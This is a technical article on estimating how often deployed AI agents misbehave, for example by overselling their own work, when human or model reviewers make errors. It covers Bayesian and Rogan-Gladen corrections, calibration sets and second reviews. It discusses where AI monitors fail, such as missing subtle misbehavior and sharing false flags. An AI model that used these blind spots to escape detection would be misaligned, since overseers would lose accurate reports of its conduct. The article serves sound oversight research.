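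The model estimates both values of σ from a prior and the data. With a weak prior that allowed large differences between studies, the 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 16%. A 16% infection rate is consistent with only 1.5% of people testing positive if the test missed more than nine infections in ten, and three sensitivity studies were too few to rule that out under the weak prior. Gelman and Carpenter thought such a low sensitivity was unrealistic, so they used a stronger prior that made large differences between studies unlikely. The interval then narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

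They then repeated the analysis with many different priors on σ. The median infection rate barely changed, but the limits of its interval did. Priors that forced the studies to be nearly identical made the interval too narrow. Very weak priors on the variation in sensitivity left the upper limit almost unconstrained. A weak prior on the variation in specificity didn't have this effect, because 13 studies provided enough information to estimate that variation.

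### Pooling several reviewers

The same hierarchy works for a team of reviewers, whether they are people, different models or one model with several prompts. Each reviewer takes the place of a study:

- p_j = Se_j·π + (1 − Sp_j)(1 − π)
- logit(Sp_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ), with a similar line for Se_j

If the team assigns transcripts to reviewers at random, π is the same for every reviewer, and differences in the shares they flag must come from chance or from their error rates.

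A simpler version, with a Beta distribution in place of the normal one, shows how each reviewer's estimate uses information from the rest of the group. Suppose the group's false-positive rates follow a Beta(2, 198) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. Each reviewer then starts with the equivalent of 2 false flags in 200 clean transcripts, and the team adds the reviewer's own results. Someone with no false flags in 50 clean transcripts gets an estimate of 2/250, or 0.8%, instead of an implausible 0%. Someone with 3 in 50 gets 5/250, or 2%, instead of 6%. For a reviewer with no false flags in 2,000, the group has little effect on the estimate, which is 2/2,200, or 0.09%.

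In the full hierarchical model, the data from all the reviewers determine how strong this pull is. If the reviewers have similar results, the pull is strong. But a small group gives little information about how much its members differ, as the three sensitivity studies in the Santa Clara case showed, so a team with three reviewers would have to rely on its prior for σ.

Even modest variation among reviewers is a problem when misbehavior is rare. If the typical specificity is 99% and σ is 0.3, about a third of reviewers will have a false-positive rate outside the range from 0.74% to 1.35%. A new reviewer with no clean calibration transcripts could easily add an error several times as large as a true misbehavior rate of 0.1%.

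A reviewer's two error rates may also be related. Gelman and Carpenter note that tests with higher sensitivity generally have lower specificity, but that differences in overall test quality move both in the same direction. Similarly, a stricter reviewer flags more bad transcripts but also more clean ones, while a more accurate reviewer flags more bad ones and fewer clean ones. Gelman and Carpenter suggest that it may be better to put priors on strictness and accuracy than on sensitivity and specificity.

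*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) evaluates automated judges using a hierarchical model with a separate sensitivity and specificity for each judge. It also treats the human labels as uncertain. If two people call an item positive and one calls it negative, the probability that it is positive follows a Beta(2.5, 1.5) distribution, with a mean of about 63%, whereas a majority vote would count it as positive. This is useful for borderline transcripts because a disputed label adds uncertainty to the judge's error rates instead of counting fully as a mistake or a success.

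### A simulation of a million surveys

Flor and colleagues also used their simulation of confidence intervals to compare Bayesian estimates with Rogan-Gladen ones. The 1,000 scenarios each had a true prevalence between 0 and 100%, a sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 100%, a survey of 50 to 2,000 people and validation studies of 50 to 5,000 samples. For each scenario, they simulated 1,000 surveys, then fitted a Bayesian model that placed a flat prior on prevalence and used validation counts to estimate the test's error rates.

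The two methods made similar errors, with a correlation of 0.92, and the Bayesian errors were about 6% smaller on average. The Bayesian estimates did noticeably better in surveys where the Rogan-Gladen estimate fell outside the possible range and was truncated. In those surveys, the Bayesian errors were roughly balanced around zero, while the Rogan-Gladen errors were lopsided. The Bayesian intervals were slightly narrower than the Lang-Reiczigel intervals and about equally reliable. Flor and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method, but consider the Rogan-Gladen estimate with a Lang-Reiczigel interval an acceptable alternative.

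This result favors the Bayesian method more than a study of rare misbehavior would, because the simulation's true rates are spread evenly, exactly matching the flat prior. In the running example, the same prior gives a posterior mean four times too high.

### Bounds on the judge's error rates

A team can also limit the possible error rates without choosing a full prior. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for estimating an AI system's failure rate from a small set of outputs with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with only judge labels. It has three steps:

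1. Use the human-labeled outputs to calculate a 75% credible interval for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate, starting from flat priors.
2. Write down the probability of all the labels in both sets, as a function of the failure rate and the two error rates.
3. Find the values that make this probability as large as possible, keeping both error rates inside their intervals.

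Without the intervals, this is the maximum-likelihood estimator that Chen and colleagues had proposed earlier. Adding the intervals reduces random error when there are few human labels, because they limit how much the estimated error rates can vary. But it introduces some bias if the true error rates are outside the intervals, which will happen fairly often with 75% intervals.

Shen and colleagues work out this bias for the simpler case where a team fixes each error rate at a single value. As in the ordinary correction, an error in the false-positive rate matters more than an equal error in the sensitivity when misbehavior is rare, and at a true rate of 0.1% it matters 999 times as much. Collecting more data does not remove the bias, so with enough data the unconstrained estimator becomes more accurate than the one with fixed error rates.

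In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe responses from a language model, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%, mostly when there were few human labels. But the simulated failure rates in the paper were between 40% and 60%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be poorly determined when the human-labeled sample contains few cases of one kind, which is normal when misbehavior is rare.

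The bounds wouldn't change the estimate in the running example. The 75% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.67% to 1.76%, and the unconstrained estimate of 1.0% lies inside it, so the corrected rate is still 0.10%. With 95 flags, the method would return exactly zero, as clipping does. The method is more useful when the human-labeled set is a random sample of traffic, because the human labels then also provide a direct estimate of π, which can conflict with the judge's count.

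### Does the prior decide the answer?

A critic could say that a Bayesian correction only returns the analyst's priors. With the same Santa Clara blood tests, the interval's upper end was 16% under one prior and 2.1% under another. A check in Gelman and Vehtari's notebook slightly strengthens or weakens each part of the model and measures how much the results change. In the hierarchical model with weak priors on σ, the estimated infection rate was about eight times as sensitive to the priors on the average error rates as to the survey's own test results.

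Gelman and Carpenter raise this objection themselves and reply that any reasonable analysis of the same data has to make an equivalent assumption, openly or not. Treating all the validation studies as one is the same as using a prior that fixes σ at zero, and it affected the result just as much. They also point to a non-Bayesian analysis by the statistician William Fithian, who found that the validation data were incompatible with a constant specificity. Once he allowed specificity to vary, he could not rule out an infection rate of zero.

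A good reason to use priors on the reviewers' error rates is that someone has to decide how far a calibration result applies to the current reviewers and traffic, and a prior lets others see and change that decision.

The prior on π is harder to defend. The Rogan-Gladen estimate doesn't need one, and in the running example, switching between two reasonable priors changes the posterior mean from 0.33% to 0.10%. A developer who expects little misbehavior and an outside critic who expects more could each publish a posterior that mostly reflects their own expectations. A team can show how much the prior matters by reporting results under at least two priors, along with the three raw counts so that readers can repeat the calculation with their own prior.

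More data brings the two priors' estimates closer together, but a large amount is needed. With 100,000 traffic transcripts, 50,000 clean calibration transcripts and the same shares flagged, the posterior mean would be about 0.11% under the flat prior and about 0.08% under the Beta(1, 999) prior.

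## Where the reviewers' error rates come from and when they can be reused

All the methods so far take the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity from labeled transcripts. A large calibration set reduces random error in these values, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if reviewers find its transcripts easier or harder to judge than real traffic. To get the values, a team can plant misbehavior in transcripts, ask experts to label real traffic, or borrow from an earlier study. How accurate a value needs to be depends on whether it is the sensitivity or the specificity.

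### What a wrong specificity costs

Suppose the reviewers in the running example flag the expected 1.079% of transcripts. The team has the right sensitivity, 80%, but may have the wrong value for the specificity, which is actually 99%.

| Assumed specificity | Assumed false flags per 10,000 clean transcripts | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 150 | −0.54% |
| 98.9% | 110 | −0.03% |
| 99.0% | 100 | 0.10% |
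| 99.1% | 90 | 0.23% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 0.73% |
| 100% | 0 | 1.35% |

If the assumed specificity is off by half a percentage point, the corrected estimate for a true rate of 0.1% is 0.73% or −0.54%. The team can at least see from a negative rate that something may be wrong, but 0.73% looks like an ordinary result. To get an estimate between 0.05% and 0.15%, the team would have to assume a specificity between 98.96% and 99.04%.

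Reviewing more traffic narrows the interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it. With a million transcripts and an assumed specificity of exactly 99.5%, the 95% interval would run from about 0.70% to 0.75%.

Write Se′, Sp′ and J′ for the values the team assumes. The corrected rate then differs from the true rate by:

error = [(1 − π)(Sp′ − Sp) − π(Se′ − Se)]/J′

Fiedler derives an equivalent formula for a team that measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. As with random error, a wrong sensitivity matters little when the true rate π is small. If only the sensitivity is wrong, the corrected rate is π times J/J′, where J is the judge's actual sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and J′ is the same quantity calculated with the wrong sensitivity.

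A team measuring a rare behavior can therefore use a rough estimate of sensitivity but needs a very accurate estimate of specificity. The two estimates can come from different transcripts.

### Planted misbehavior

The easiest way to get transcripts that contain misbehavior is to make them, either by editing a false claim into a clean transcript or by instructing a model to misbehave. A team can produce hundreds of cases this way, and it doesn't need a panel to label them because it knows what it planted.

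The planted cases are often more obvious than real ones. A false sentence in a single message is easy to write and easy to find, but real misbehavior may show only when a reviewer compares several messages. *Catching One in Five* gives an example from its tests of an agent that takes food and drink orders. A customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge whether the agent handled this safely, a reviewer has to compare the allergy with the items in the cart.

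The study rates the judge's detection as medium for invented statistics and replies in the wrong language, very low for orders that the agent mishandled at the confirmation step, and almost zero for some defects that depend on the whole conversation. These ratings are rough and come from scripted conversations with one agent, but they show how much the choice of planted cases could matter. If reviewers caught 95% of planted false claims but only 40% of the bad transcripts in real traffic, correcting with the 95% figure would give a rate of 0.04% in the running example instead of 0.10%.

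Planted cases can also make sensitivity look too low, for example if a team designs them to fool the judge. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other models for misbehavior, points to research on detecting machine-written text, where results can depend heavily on how researchers built the benchmark and on the conditions of real use.

The clean half of a planted set is the larger risk because specificity is usually estimated from it. Dobi and colleagues find that most of Pinterest's false positives are borderline items, so the estimate depends mainly on how many borderline transcripts the calibration set contains. Suppose 4% of clean traffic is borderline, and reviewers wrongly flag 20% of those transcripts and about 0.2% of the rest. Their overall false positive rate is then about 1%.

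The corrected rate depends on the calibration set, even when the reviewers and traffic stay the same. A set with no borderline transcripts would give a specificity of 99.8% and a corrected rate of 1.09%, about the same as the raw count. A set in which half the clean transcripts were borderline, as in a deliberately difficult benchmark, would give a specificity of about 90% and a corrected rate of −13%.

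### Expert verdicts on real traffic

A random sample of real traffic contains borderline transcripts in the right proportion. If experts label 500 random transcripts, almost all will be clean, and the share of the clean transcripts that reviewers flag is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate.

The same sample provides almost no information about sensitivity. At a true rate of 0.1%, 500 transcripts contain an average of 0.5 bad ones. About 61% of such samples contain none, so the team can't calculate a sensitivity. Another 30% contain exactly one, which makes the estimated sensitivity either 0% or 100%.

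Reviewers' sensitivity can't be estimated from bad transcripts that they flagged themselves, even if an expert has confirmed them. The reviewers caught every one of these, so their sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Transcripts from user complaints avoid this problem, but they probably overrepresent misbehavior that is easy to notice.

A team also cannot reduce the number of expert labels it needs by assuming that all its traffic is free of misbehavior. Reviewers flag 1.079% of the traffic, so their specificity under that assumption would be 98.921%. The correction would then subtract every flag, and the corrected rate would be zero however often the system misbehaved.

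COVID-19 researchers knew that blood samples drawn before the pandemic were negative. For transcripts, the closest equivalent is a conversation where the misbehavior could not occur, such as a coding session in which the agent makes no claims about its work. Reviewers would rarely flag an agent for overselling in such a session, so the specificity estimate would be too high.

Pinterest sends a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues draw this subsample the same way as the main sample because risky content may be harder to label, in which case a validation set chosen for convenience would misstate the error rates. The job site Indeed also warns about human-checked samples with too many easy, difficult or unusual records.

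For a rare behavior, it makes sense to estimate specificity from randomly sampled traffic labeled by experts, and sensitivity from planted cases or from real cases found without the reviewers' help. The planted cases should be as varied and subtle as the misbehavior the team expects, but a moderate error in the sensitivity estimate does little harm.

### Values from earlier studies

Using published error rates avoids the work of measuring new ones, and medical researchers have often tested whether such rates carry over to new studies. *Accuracy of the direct agglutination test for diagnosis of visceral leishmaniasis* combines 63 studies of a blood test for a parasitic disease, with 20,364 participants. The pooled sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, with 95% credible intervals of 90–98% and 88–98%. But the intervals for the sensitivity and specificity expected in a new study were 8–100%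 and 9–100%.

The first pair of intervals estimates the average across studies, while the second predicts where a new study's result would fall. A team that reuses an error rate from earlier studies needs the second kind, because its own traffic is effectively a new study. The hierarchical models in the previous section can produce these intervals, but they are informative only if the earlier studies agree reasonably well.

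*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Validation Studies on a Diabetes Case Definition* is closer to transcript review, because it examines a rule for identifying diabetes from administrative health records. The pooled specificity from six studies was 97.9%, but the region predicted for a future study ran from about 80% to almost 100%. Even the pooled value had an interval of 96.5% to 98.8%, which is almost 30 times as wide as the range of specificities that would give a usable estimate in the running example.

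Published values can also refer to a different unit from the one the correction needs. *Catching One in Five* gives the judge's sensitivity as 2 out of 9 recurring patterns of defects in one batch of conversations and 0 out of 23 individual defects in another. The paper does not combine these figures because they count different things. If the flagged share is a share of conversations, the correction needs the probability that the judge flags a bad conversation, and neither figure gives that.

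The same paper shows that a judge can have very different error rates depending on which output counts as a flag. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. The system's pass-or-fail gate failed none of them, because its designers had not connected it to the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, and in every one the agent had not responded. An error rate measured on the judge's notes therefore could not be used to correct the gate's count.

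A model judge's error rates are also specific to the model version and prompt, and at Pinterest they differed considerably between Gemini and GPT-5.4. Pinterest keeps the model version fixed where it can and retests the labeling on updated sets of expert-labeled examples.

Reusing error rates within a single study requires the same care. Kim and colleagues estimated their judge's error rates on 164 pairs of criticisms from peer reviews, where the judge decided whether the two criticisms were similar. They applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, about 400 times as many, and acknowledged that the correction assumes constant sensitivity and specificity across all of them. A larger set of pairs reduces the random error in the apparent rate but does not test that assumption.

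### When the reference labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the expert labels are correct. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption and list it among the limitations of their method. They suggest that where people systematically disagree, we may have to estimate a distribution of human judgments instead of a single true rate.

Suppose experts find all ten bad transcripts among 10,000 but also wrongly agree with 20 of the reviewers' 100 false flags. The experts would label 30 transcripts as bad, a rate of 0.3%. Judged against these labels, the reviewers catch 28 of 30 bad transcripts, a sensitivity of 93%, and wrongly flag 80 of 9,970 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 0.80%. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives:

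(0.0108 − 0.0080)/(0.933 − 0.008) = 0.30%

When the calibration set is a random sample of the traffic, the corrected rate equals, apart from random error, the share of transcripts that the experts would have labeled bad if they had read them all, including their mistakes. Measuring a true rate of 0.1% therefore requires experts with a false-positive rate well below 0.1%. If they wrongly label one clean transcript in 200 as bad, the corrected rate will be about 0.6%, however good the reviewers are.

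Experts can also miss misbehavior. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) analyzes medical tests evaluated against a reference test that misses some cases. In the data it examines, the sensitivity calculated against the reference is higher than the true sensitivity, and the gap grows as the reference test gets worse.

This can happen when both tests miss the same difficult cases. Suppose experts recognize 80 of 100 bad transcripts, and reviewers flag 72 of those 80 but only 8 of the 20 that the experts missed. The reviewers' true sensitivity is 80%, but the calculation leaves out the 20 missed transcripts and gives 72 out of 80, or 90%. For a rare behavior, this would lower the corrected rate only slightly, from 0.10% to 0.09%. The 20 transcripts would matter more if they were included as clean transcripts in a small calibration set, where each correct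 flag would count as a false positive.

Results vary with the reference standard. In the review of diabetes studies, the case definition's sensitivity was 74–76% in the three studies that used patients' survey answers as the reference, and 84–92% in the three that used medical charts. The studies also differed in other ways, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

A second check can remove some expert errors. In one batch for *Catching One in Five*, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. A second reviewer, told to try to refute each one, confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22 as artifacts of the review. Pinterest compares its model's measurements with the majority vote of three people before it launches a new measure. Dobi and colleagues report that this majority vote differs measurably from a single person's labels. A team could use disagreements between experts to estimate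 how often a panel errs, but the estimate would miss errors that experts share because they misunderstand the policy in the same way.

### When misbehavior becomes more or less common

A calibration set usually contains a much higher share of bad transcripts than the traffic does, and the share in the traffic can change from month to month. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid in both cases if the reviewers' errors depend only on the true label, because sensitivity and specificity then stay the same.

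Other ways of using calibration labels don't have this property. The table compares four methods that Lee and colleagues discuss, using the reviewers from the running example. Half of the calibration set is bad, compared with 0.1% of the traffic, and both samples are large enough for random error to be negligible.

| Method | What it takes from the calibration set | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
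| Use the calibration set's own rate | The share of bad transcripts | 50% |
| Reweight flagged and passed transcripts | The share of each that is bad | 17.7% |
| Add the average difference between the labels | The gap between the expert rate and the flagged share | 10.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.10% |

The second method fails because precision depends on how common misbehavior is. In the calibration set, 17% of the transcripts that reviewers pass are bad, and the method applies the same rate to the traffic. The first three methods are valid when the calibration set is a random sample of the traffic, and in that case some have less random error than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

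Lee and colleagues ran a less extreme simulation in which half of the test answers were correct and the share of correct answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. But they gave the judge the same error rates in both sets, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real judges' error rates are the same in both.

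Lee and colleagues say that changes in the length and style of responses could make reused error rates inaccurate. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 0.5% of short clean transcripts and 3% of long ones, perhaps because long sessions contain more claims to check. If 20% of transcripts are long, the overall false-positive rate is 1%, as in the running example. If users then give the agent bigger tasks and the share of long transcripts rises to 30%, the false-positive rate rises to 1.25%, even though reviewers are as accurate as before on both short and long transcripts. A team that still assumes 1% will report a misbehavior rate of 0.42% when the true rate is still 0.10%.

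Separate error rates for short and long transcripts would solve this, as Lee and colleagues suggest. But each group then needs its own clean calibration transcripts, and the team has to know in advance which characteristics affect the error rates.

A test's specificity sometimes changes along with the prevalence of a condition. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* discusses conditions that doctors define by a threshold on a continuous measurement. A population with more people above the threshold may also have more people just below it, who are the healthy people a test is most likely to flag. The article cites an analysis of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between prevalence and a test's sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

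Overselling resembles such a condition, since claims range from accurate through slightly generous to false. A model that oversells more often probably also makes more borderline claims. If a judge followed the medical pattern, its specificity would fall by 0.09 to 0.45 percentage points as the true rate rose from 0.1% to 1%. Without a correction for that fall, the estimated rate would rise to between 1.1% and 1.6%, which would correctly show an increase but overstate its size. The medical figures come from much more common conditions, so the size of the effect for rare misbehavior is a guess.

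Pinterest's experience suggests that changes like these are routine. Dobi and colleagues attribute day-to-day movements in the measured rate in many policy areas less to sampling error than to labeling problems and changes in the mix of topics. They normally report the raw rate while monitoring the model's error rates. They recommend applying the correction, with a validation set from the same period, once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate. If an investigation shows that labeling errors caused an apparent change, Pinterest re-estimates the error rates and recalculates the results for the affected days.

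### Comparing two systems

Developers often care less about the exact misbehavior rate than about whether a new model is better than the old one. If reviewers make errors at the same rates for both models, the false-positive rate cancels, as in the formula that Gullen and colleagues gave, and the difference is:

π₁ − π₂ = (p₁ − p₂)/J

An error in the assumed specificity therefore affects the estimated difference only through J. In the earlier example of two systems with true rates of 1% and 0.1%, assuming a specificity of 99.5% instead of 99% changes the estimated difference from 0.90 to 0.89 percentage points. The same error added 0.63 points to the estimate of a single rate.

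Random error in the specificity also cancels, as it did between two months of traffic, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the traffic samples. If both models answer the same prompts, the team can reduce this error by comparing the labels prompt by prompt, as Fiedler does, because both models tend to misbehave on the same prompts.

All of this depends on reviewers having the same error rates for both models. Suppose both models misbehave in 0.1% of transcripts, but reviewers have a specificity of 99% for the first and 98.5% for the second, perhaps because the second writes longer reports with more claims. Reviewers then flag 1.08% and 1.58% of transcripts. Correcting both figures with the 99% specificity gives rates of 0.10% and 0.73%, so the second model appears to misbehave seven times as often as the first. With enough transcripts, the difference would be highly statistically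 significant.

### Fiedler's test of shared error rates

Fiedler first studied this problem in simulations where one model's true accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than the other's. The judge was equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers, but better at judging the more accurate model. In the first set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher for that model, and Fiedler varied the judge's overall quality. When both models got the same correction, the 95% intervals contained the true difference too rarely, even for moderately good judges, and the bias grew as J fell.

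In the second set, the first model had a J of 0.3, and Fiedler gradually increased the second model's J. When the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw difference. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed much of the bias, but the results varied a lot from run to run.

Fiedler then tested a shared correction on the MMLU-Pro comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B from the section on unstable estimates. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the reference labels, and a third of the questions formed the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only Qwen's calibration labels, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma a new one without labels.

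Fiedler counts a correct answer as positive. The table shows the results for biology with a wrong answer counted as positive instead, as in the other calculations here.

| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma minus Qwen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the judge flagged (sensitivity) | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Right answers that the judge flagged (false-positive rate) | 25% | 1% | +24 |
| True share of wrong answers | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 |
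| Share flagged | 30.1% | 17.4% | +12.7 |
| Estimate with shared correction | 75.6% | 42.3% | +33.0 |

(The last estimates are medians from a bootstrap, so the difference doesn't exactly match the two rates.)

Gemma gave fewer wrong answers than Qwen, but the shared correction made its error rate look 33 points higher, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Gemma's raw error rate was already 12.7 points higher than Qwen's, and the correction divided this difference by Qwen's J of 0.38, which made it more than twice as large. Fiedler calls the result a sign reversal, but dividing by a positive J cannot change the sign of a difference.

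The error came mainly from the judge rejecting good reasoning from Gemma. It wrongly flagged a quarter of Gemma's right answers and hardly any of Qwen's, so the specificity did not cancel as it should have. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference clearly excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer but gave the very wide interval described earlier.

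Fiedler recommends checking the gap in J before sharing a correction, but says a small gap doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the gap in J included zero. The shared correction still made Gemma's error rate look 8.9 points higher than Qwen's, with an interval that excluded zero.

The gap in J can also be misleading because it adds the differences in sensitivity and specificity, which can offset each other. On engineering questions, Mistral Large flagged 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a clear difference. It also wrongly flagged 30% of Gemma's right answers and 35% of Qwen's, which partly offset the difference in sensitivity, and the interval for the gap in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead in accuracy, when the true difference was 1.2 points.

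When misbehavior is rare, the difference in J between two models is an especially poor check. If reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% for one model, and 80.5% and 98.5% for another, J is the same for both. A shared correction would still create a false difference of about 0.63 percentage points between the models' misbehavior rates. Comparing the two specificities directly is a better test.

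That test needs about 7,700 reference-labeled clean transcripts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 99% and 98.5% at the usual 5% significance level. A few hundred labels were enough for Fiedler's questions because about a quarter of the answers were wrong and the judge's error rates differed by more.

A shared correction is appealing largely because a new model needs no new reference labels, but checking the correction takes away part of that saving. Fiedler suggests that a team can share error rates in later evaluations once it has established that they are stable for a particular judge and set of models. A model outside that set would need its own check, because it may write in a way that the judge flags more often.

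## Second reviews and other ways to use scarce labels

The methods described so far need thousands of clean reference labels because they subtract an expected number of false flags, and a small error in that number can exceed the number of true cases. A team can avoid the subtraction by having an expert panel reread each flagged transcript and reject the false flags.

### Rechecking the flags

Some transcripts are both bad and flagged. Their share of all transcripts equals the flagged share times the precision, p × precision. It also equals the true rate times the sensitivity, π × Se. Setting the two equal and dividing by Se gives:

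π = p × precision/Se

Chen and colleagues derive the same relation from Bayes' rule, solved for the precision. The relation doesn't include specificity because the panel's verdicts on the flags take its place.

In the running example, a panel rechecks all 108 flags and confirms 8. The precision is 8/108, and the estimate is 0.0108 × (8/108)/0.80, or 0.10%. The 108 cancels, so the estimate is the number of confirmed flags divided by the number of transcripts and by the sensitivity.

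The random error now comes mainly from the count of confirmed flags. A count of 8 typically varies by √8, or 2.8, so the standard error is 2.8/(10,000 × 0.80), or 0.035 percentage points. Uncertainty in the sensitivity raises it only to 0.036. The Rogan-Gladen estimate had a standard error of 0.58 points, even though the team had labeled 500 clean transcripts for it. With the recheck, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.20%, so the team can now say that the system misbehaves and roughly how often.

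A wrong sensitivity does about as much harm as in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

The method depends on the panel rarely confirming false flags. If the panel wrongly confirms 5% of the 100 false flags, it confirms 13 flags instead of 8, and the estimate rises to 13/(10,000 × 0.80), or about 0.16%. To keep this error below 0.01 percentage points, the panel would have to confirm fewer than one in a hundred false flags. This is hard because the only clean transcripts the panel sees are those a reviewer has already wrongly flagged, and at Pinterest most of those are borderline. The panel may also be inclined to agree with the first reviewer if it knows that every transcript was flagged. Mixing in some passed transcripts without identifying them would reduce this tendency.

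In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) used a version of this method on security weaknesses in MCP servers, the programs that connect AI applications to outside tools. An automated scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers and reported at least one serious weakness in 11.14% of them. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and multiplied the share of servers with each kind of weakness by the scanner's precision for that kind. This lowered the overall figure to about 7.6%.

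The precision had to be specific to each kind of weakness. Of 42 findings about software dependencies without a fixed version, 39 (93%) were correct, because a single line of code is enough to tell whether the version is fixed. Only 7 of 42 findings about command injection (17%) were correct, because that weakness depends on what the program later does with a piece of text. The average precision of 56% would have been far too low for the first kind and far too high for the second.

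Kraishan did not divide by the sensitivity and therefore calls the corrected rates lower bounds, which may be well below the true rates. Only 2 of 120 unflagged files contained a real weakness, which the paper describes as a small miss rate, but the scanner left about 244,000 files unflagged. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 of the unflagged files contained a weakness, compared with roughly 2,600 correct findings among the 4,719 that the scanner reported. The scanner may have missed more weaknesses than it found, though two cases are too few to be confident of this.

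The same difficulty arises if a team measures missed transcripts directly. In the running example, 2 of the 9,892 passed transcripts are bad. A panel that read 500 of them would probably find neither. If it found one, that transcript would count as about 20 in the estimate, raising the estimated rate to 0.28%. This is another reason to estimate sensitivity from planted cases.

### Requiring two flags

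If experts are too expensive, a second ordinary reviewer can recheck the flags instead. A transcript then counts as flagged only if both reviewers flag it. Suppose the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent:

- The false-positive rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.
- The sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64.

Among 10,000 transcripts, the pair correctly flags 6.4 on average and wrongly flags 1. Precision rises from 7% to 86%. The apparent rate is 0.074%, now below the true rate. With the pair's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.00074 − 0.0001)/(0.64 − 0.0001), or 0.10%. The second reviewer needs to read only the 108 transcripts that the first one flagged.

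Shared mistakes undo most of this gain. If the second reviewer repeats 20 of the first reviewer's 100 false flags, the pair's false-positive rate is 0.2%, and a team that assumes it is 0.01% will report a misbehavior rate of about 0.40%.

Reviewers probably share mistakes. Dobi and colleagues compared one trained reviewer with a majority vote of three on items that experts had already labeled. In one policy area, the vote lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points. One of the models they tested had a rate 2.7 points below the single reviewer's, so the single reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If three reviewers made independent errors at that rate, their majority vote would wrongly flag only about 0.2% of clean items, a drop of 2.5 points, and a higher starting rate would have left room for a larger drop. The smaller drop they observed is what one would expect if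 some clean items look bad to almost everyone, though chance may explain part of the gap.

Models can share mistakes too, for example when they are given the same incomplete prompt, as the judges of the bank agents were. Using models from different developers with separately written prompts should help. But in the same Pinterest test, a majority vote of three different models had the same false-positive rate as the two models that tied for the lowest rate, though it caught more violations than either of them.

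The team can measure the pair's error rates as if it were one reviewer, by running both reviewers on the calibration set and counting the transcripts that both flag. This is difficult because the false-positive rate it needs to measure is so low. When an event doesn't occur in m independent tries, its probability is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. If the pair flags none of 500 clean transcripts, its false-positive rate could still be 0.6%, six times the true misbehavior rate. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean transcripts, so it is much less work to have a panel look at the handful of transcripts that both reviewers flagged.

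### Choosing transcripts by a suspicion score

A random sample of 10,000 transcripts contains only about ten bad ones, and reviewing the same transcripts again doesn't add more. Score-based sampling puts more of them in the sample. A classifier gives every transcript a suspicion score, and the team samples high-scoring transcripts at a higher rate than low-scoring ones. The team then weights each reviewed transcript by one over its chance of selection, so that the weighted sample represents all the traffic.

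Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest does this every day:

1. A safety model that the company already runs gives each item a risk score. Items without a score get the day's median.
2. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its number of views times its score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero.
3. The system draws a fixed number of items, typically 10,000 to 100,000 depending on the policy area, and a language model labels them.
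4. For each drawn item, the system divides the number of views by the chance of drawing it. The total for violating items divided by the total for all items is the estimated share of views that went to violating content.

The system uses the score only to choose which items to draw, not as a label. Over a year, using the score raised the share of sampled items labeled as violations by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. The estimate stays unbiased even if the score becomes less accurate. In a simulation with a seriously degraded score, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, though the interval was 63% wider.

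Favoring high-scoring items too strongly can widen the interval. The selection formula can raise the score to a power, and higher powers favor high-scoring items more. In the simulation, where 0.5% of items violated the policy, multiplying by the plain score narrowed the interval by 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. With the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

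That simulation used labels without errors. To see what false flags do, suppose the traffic is a million transcripts and 1,000 of them are bad. A classifier gives 50,000 transcripts a high score, including 800 of the bad ones. The reviewers from the running example read 5,000 of the high-scoring transcripts and 5,000 of the rest.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the traffic | 50,000 | 950,000 |
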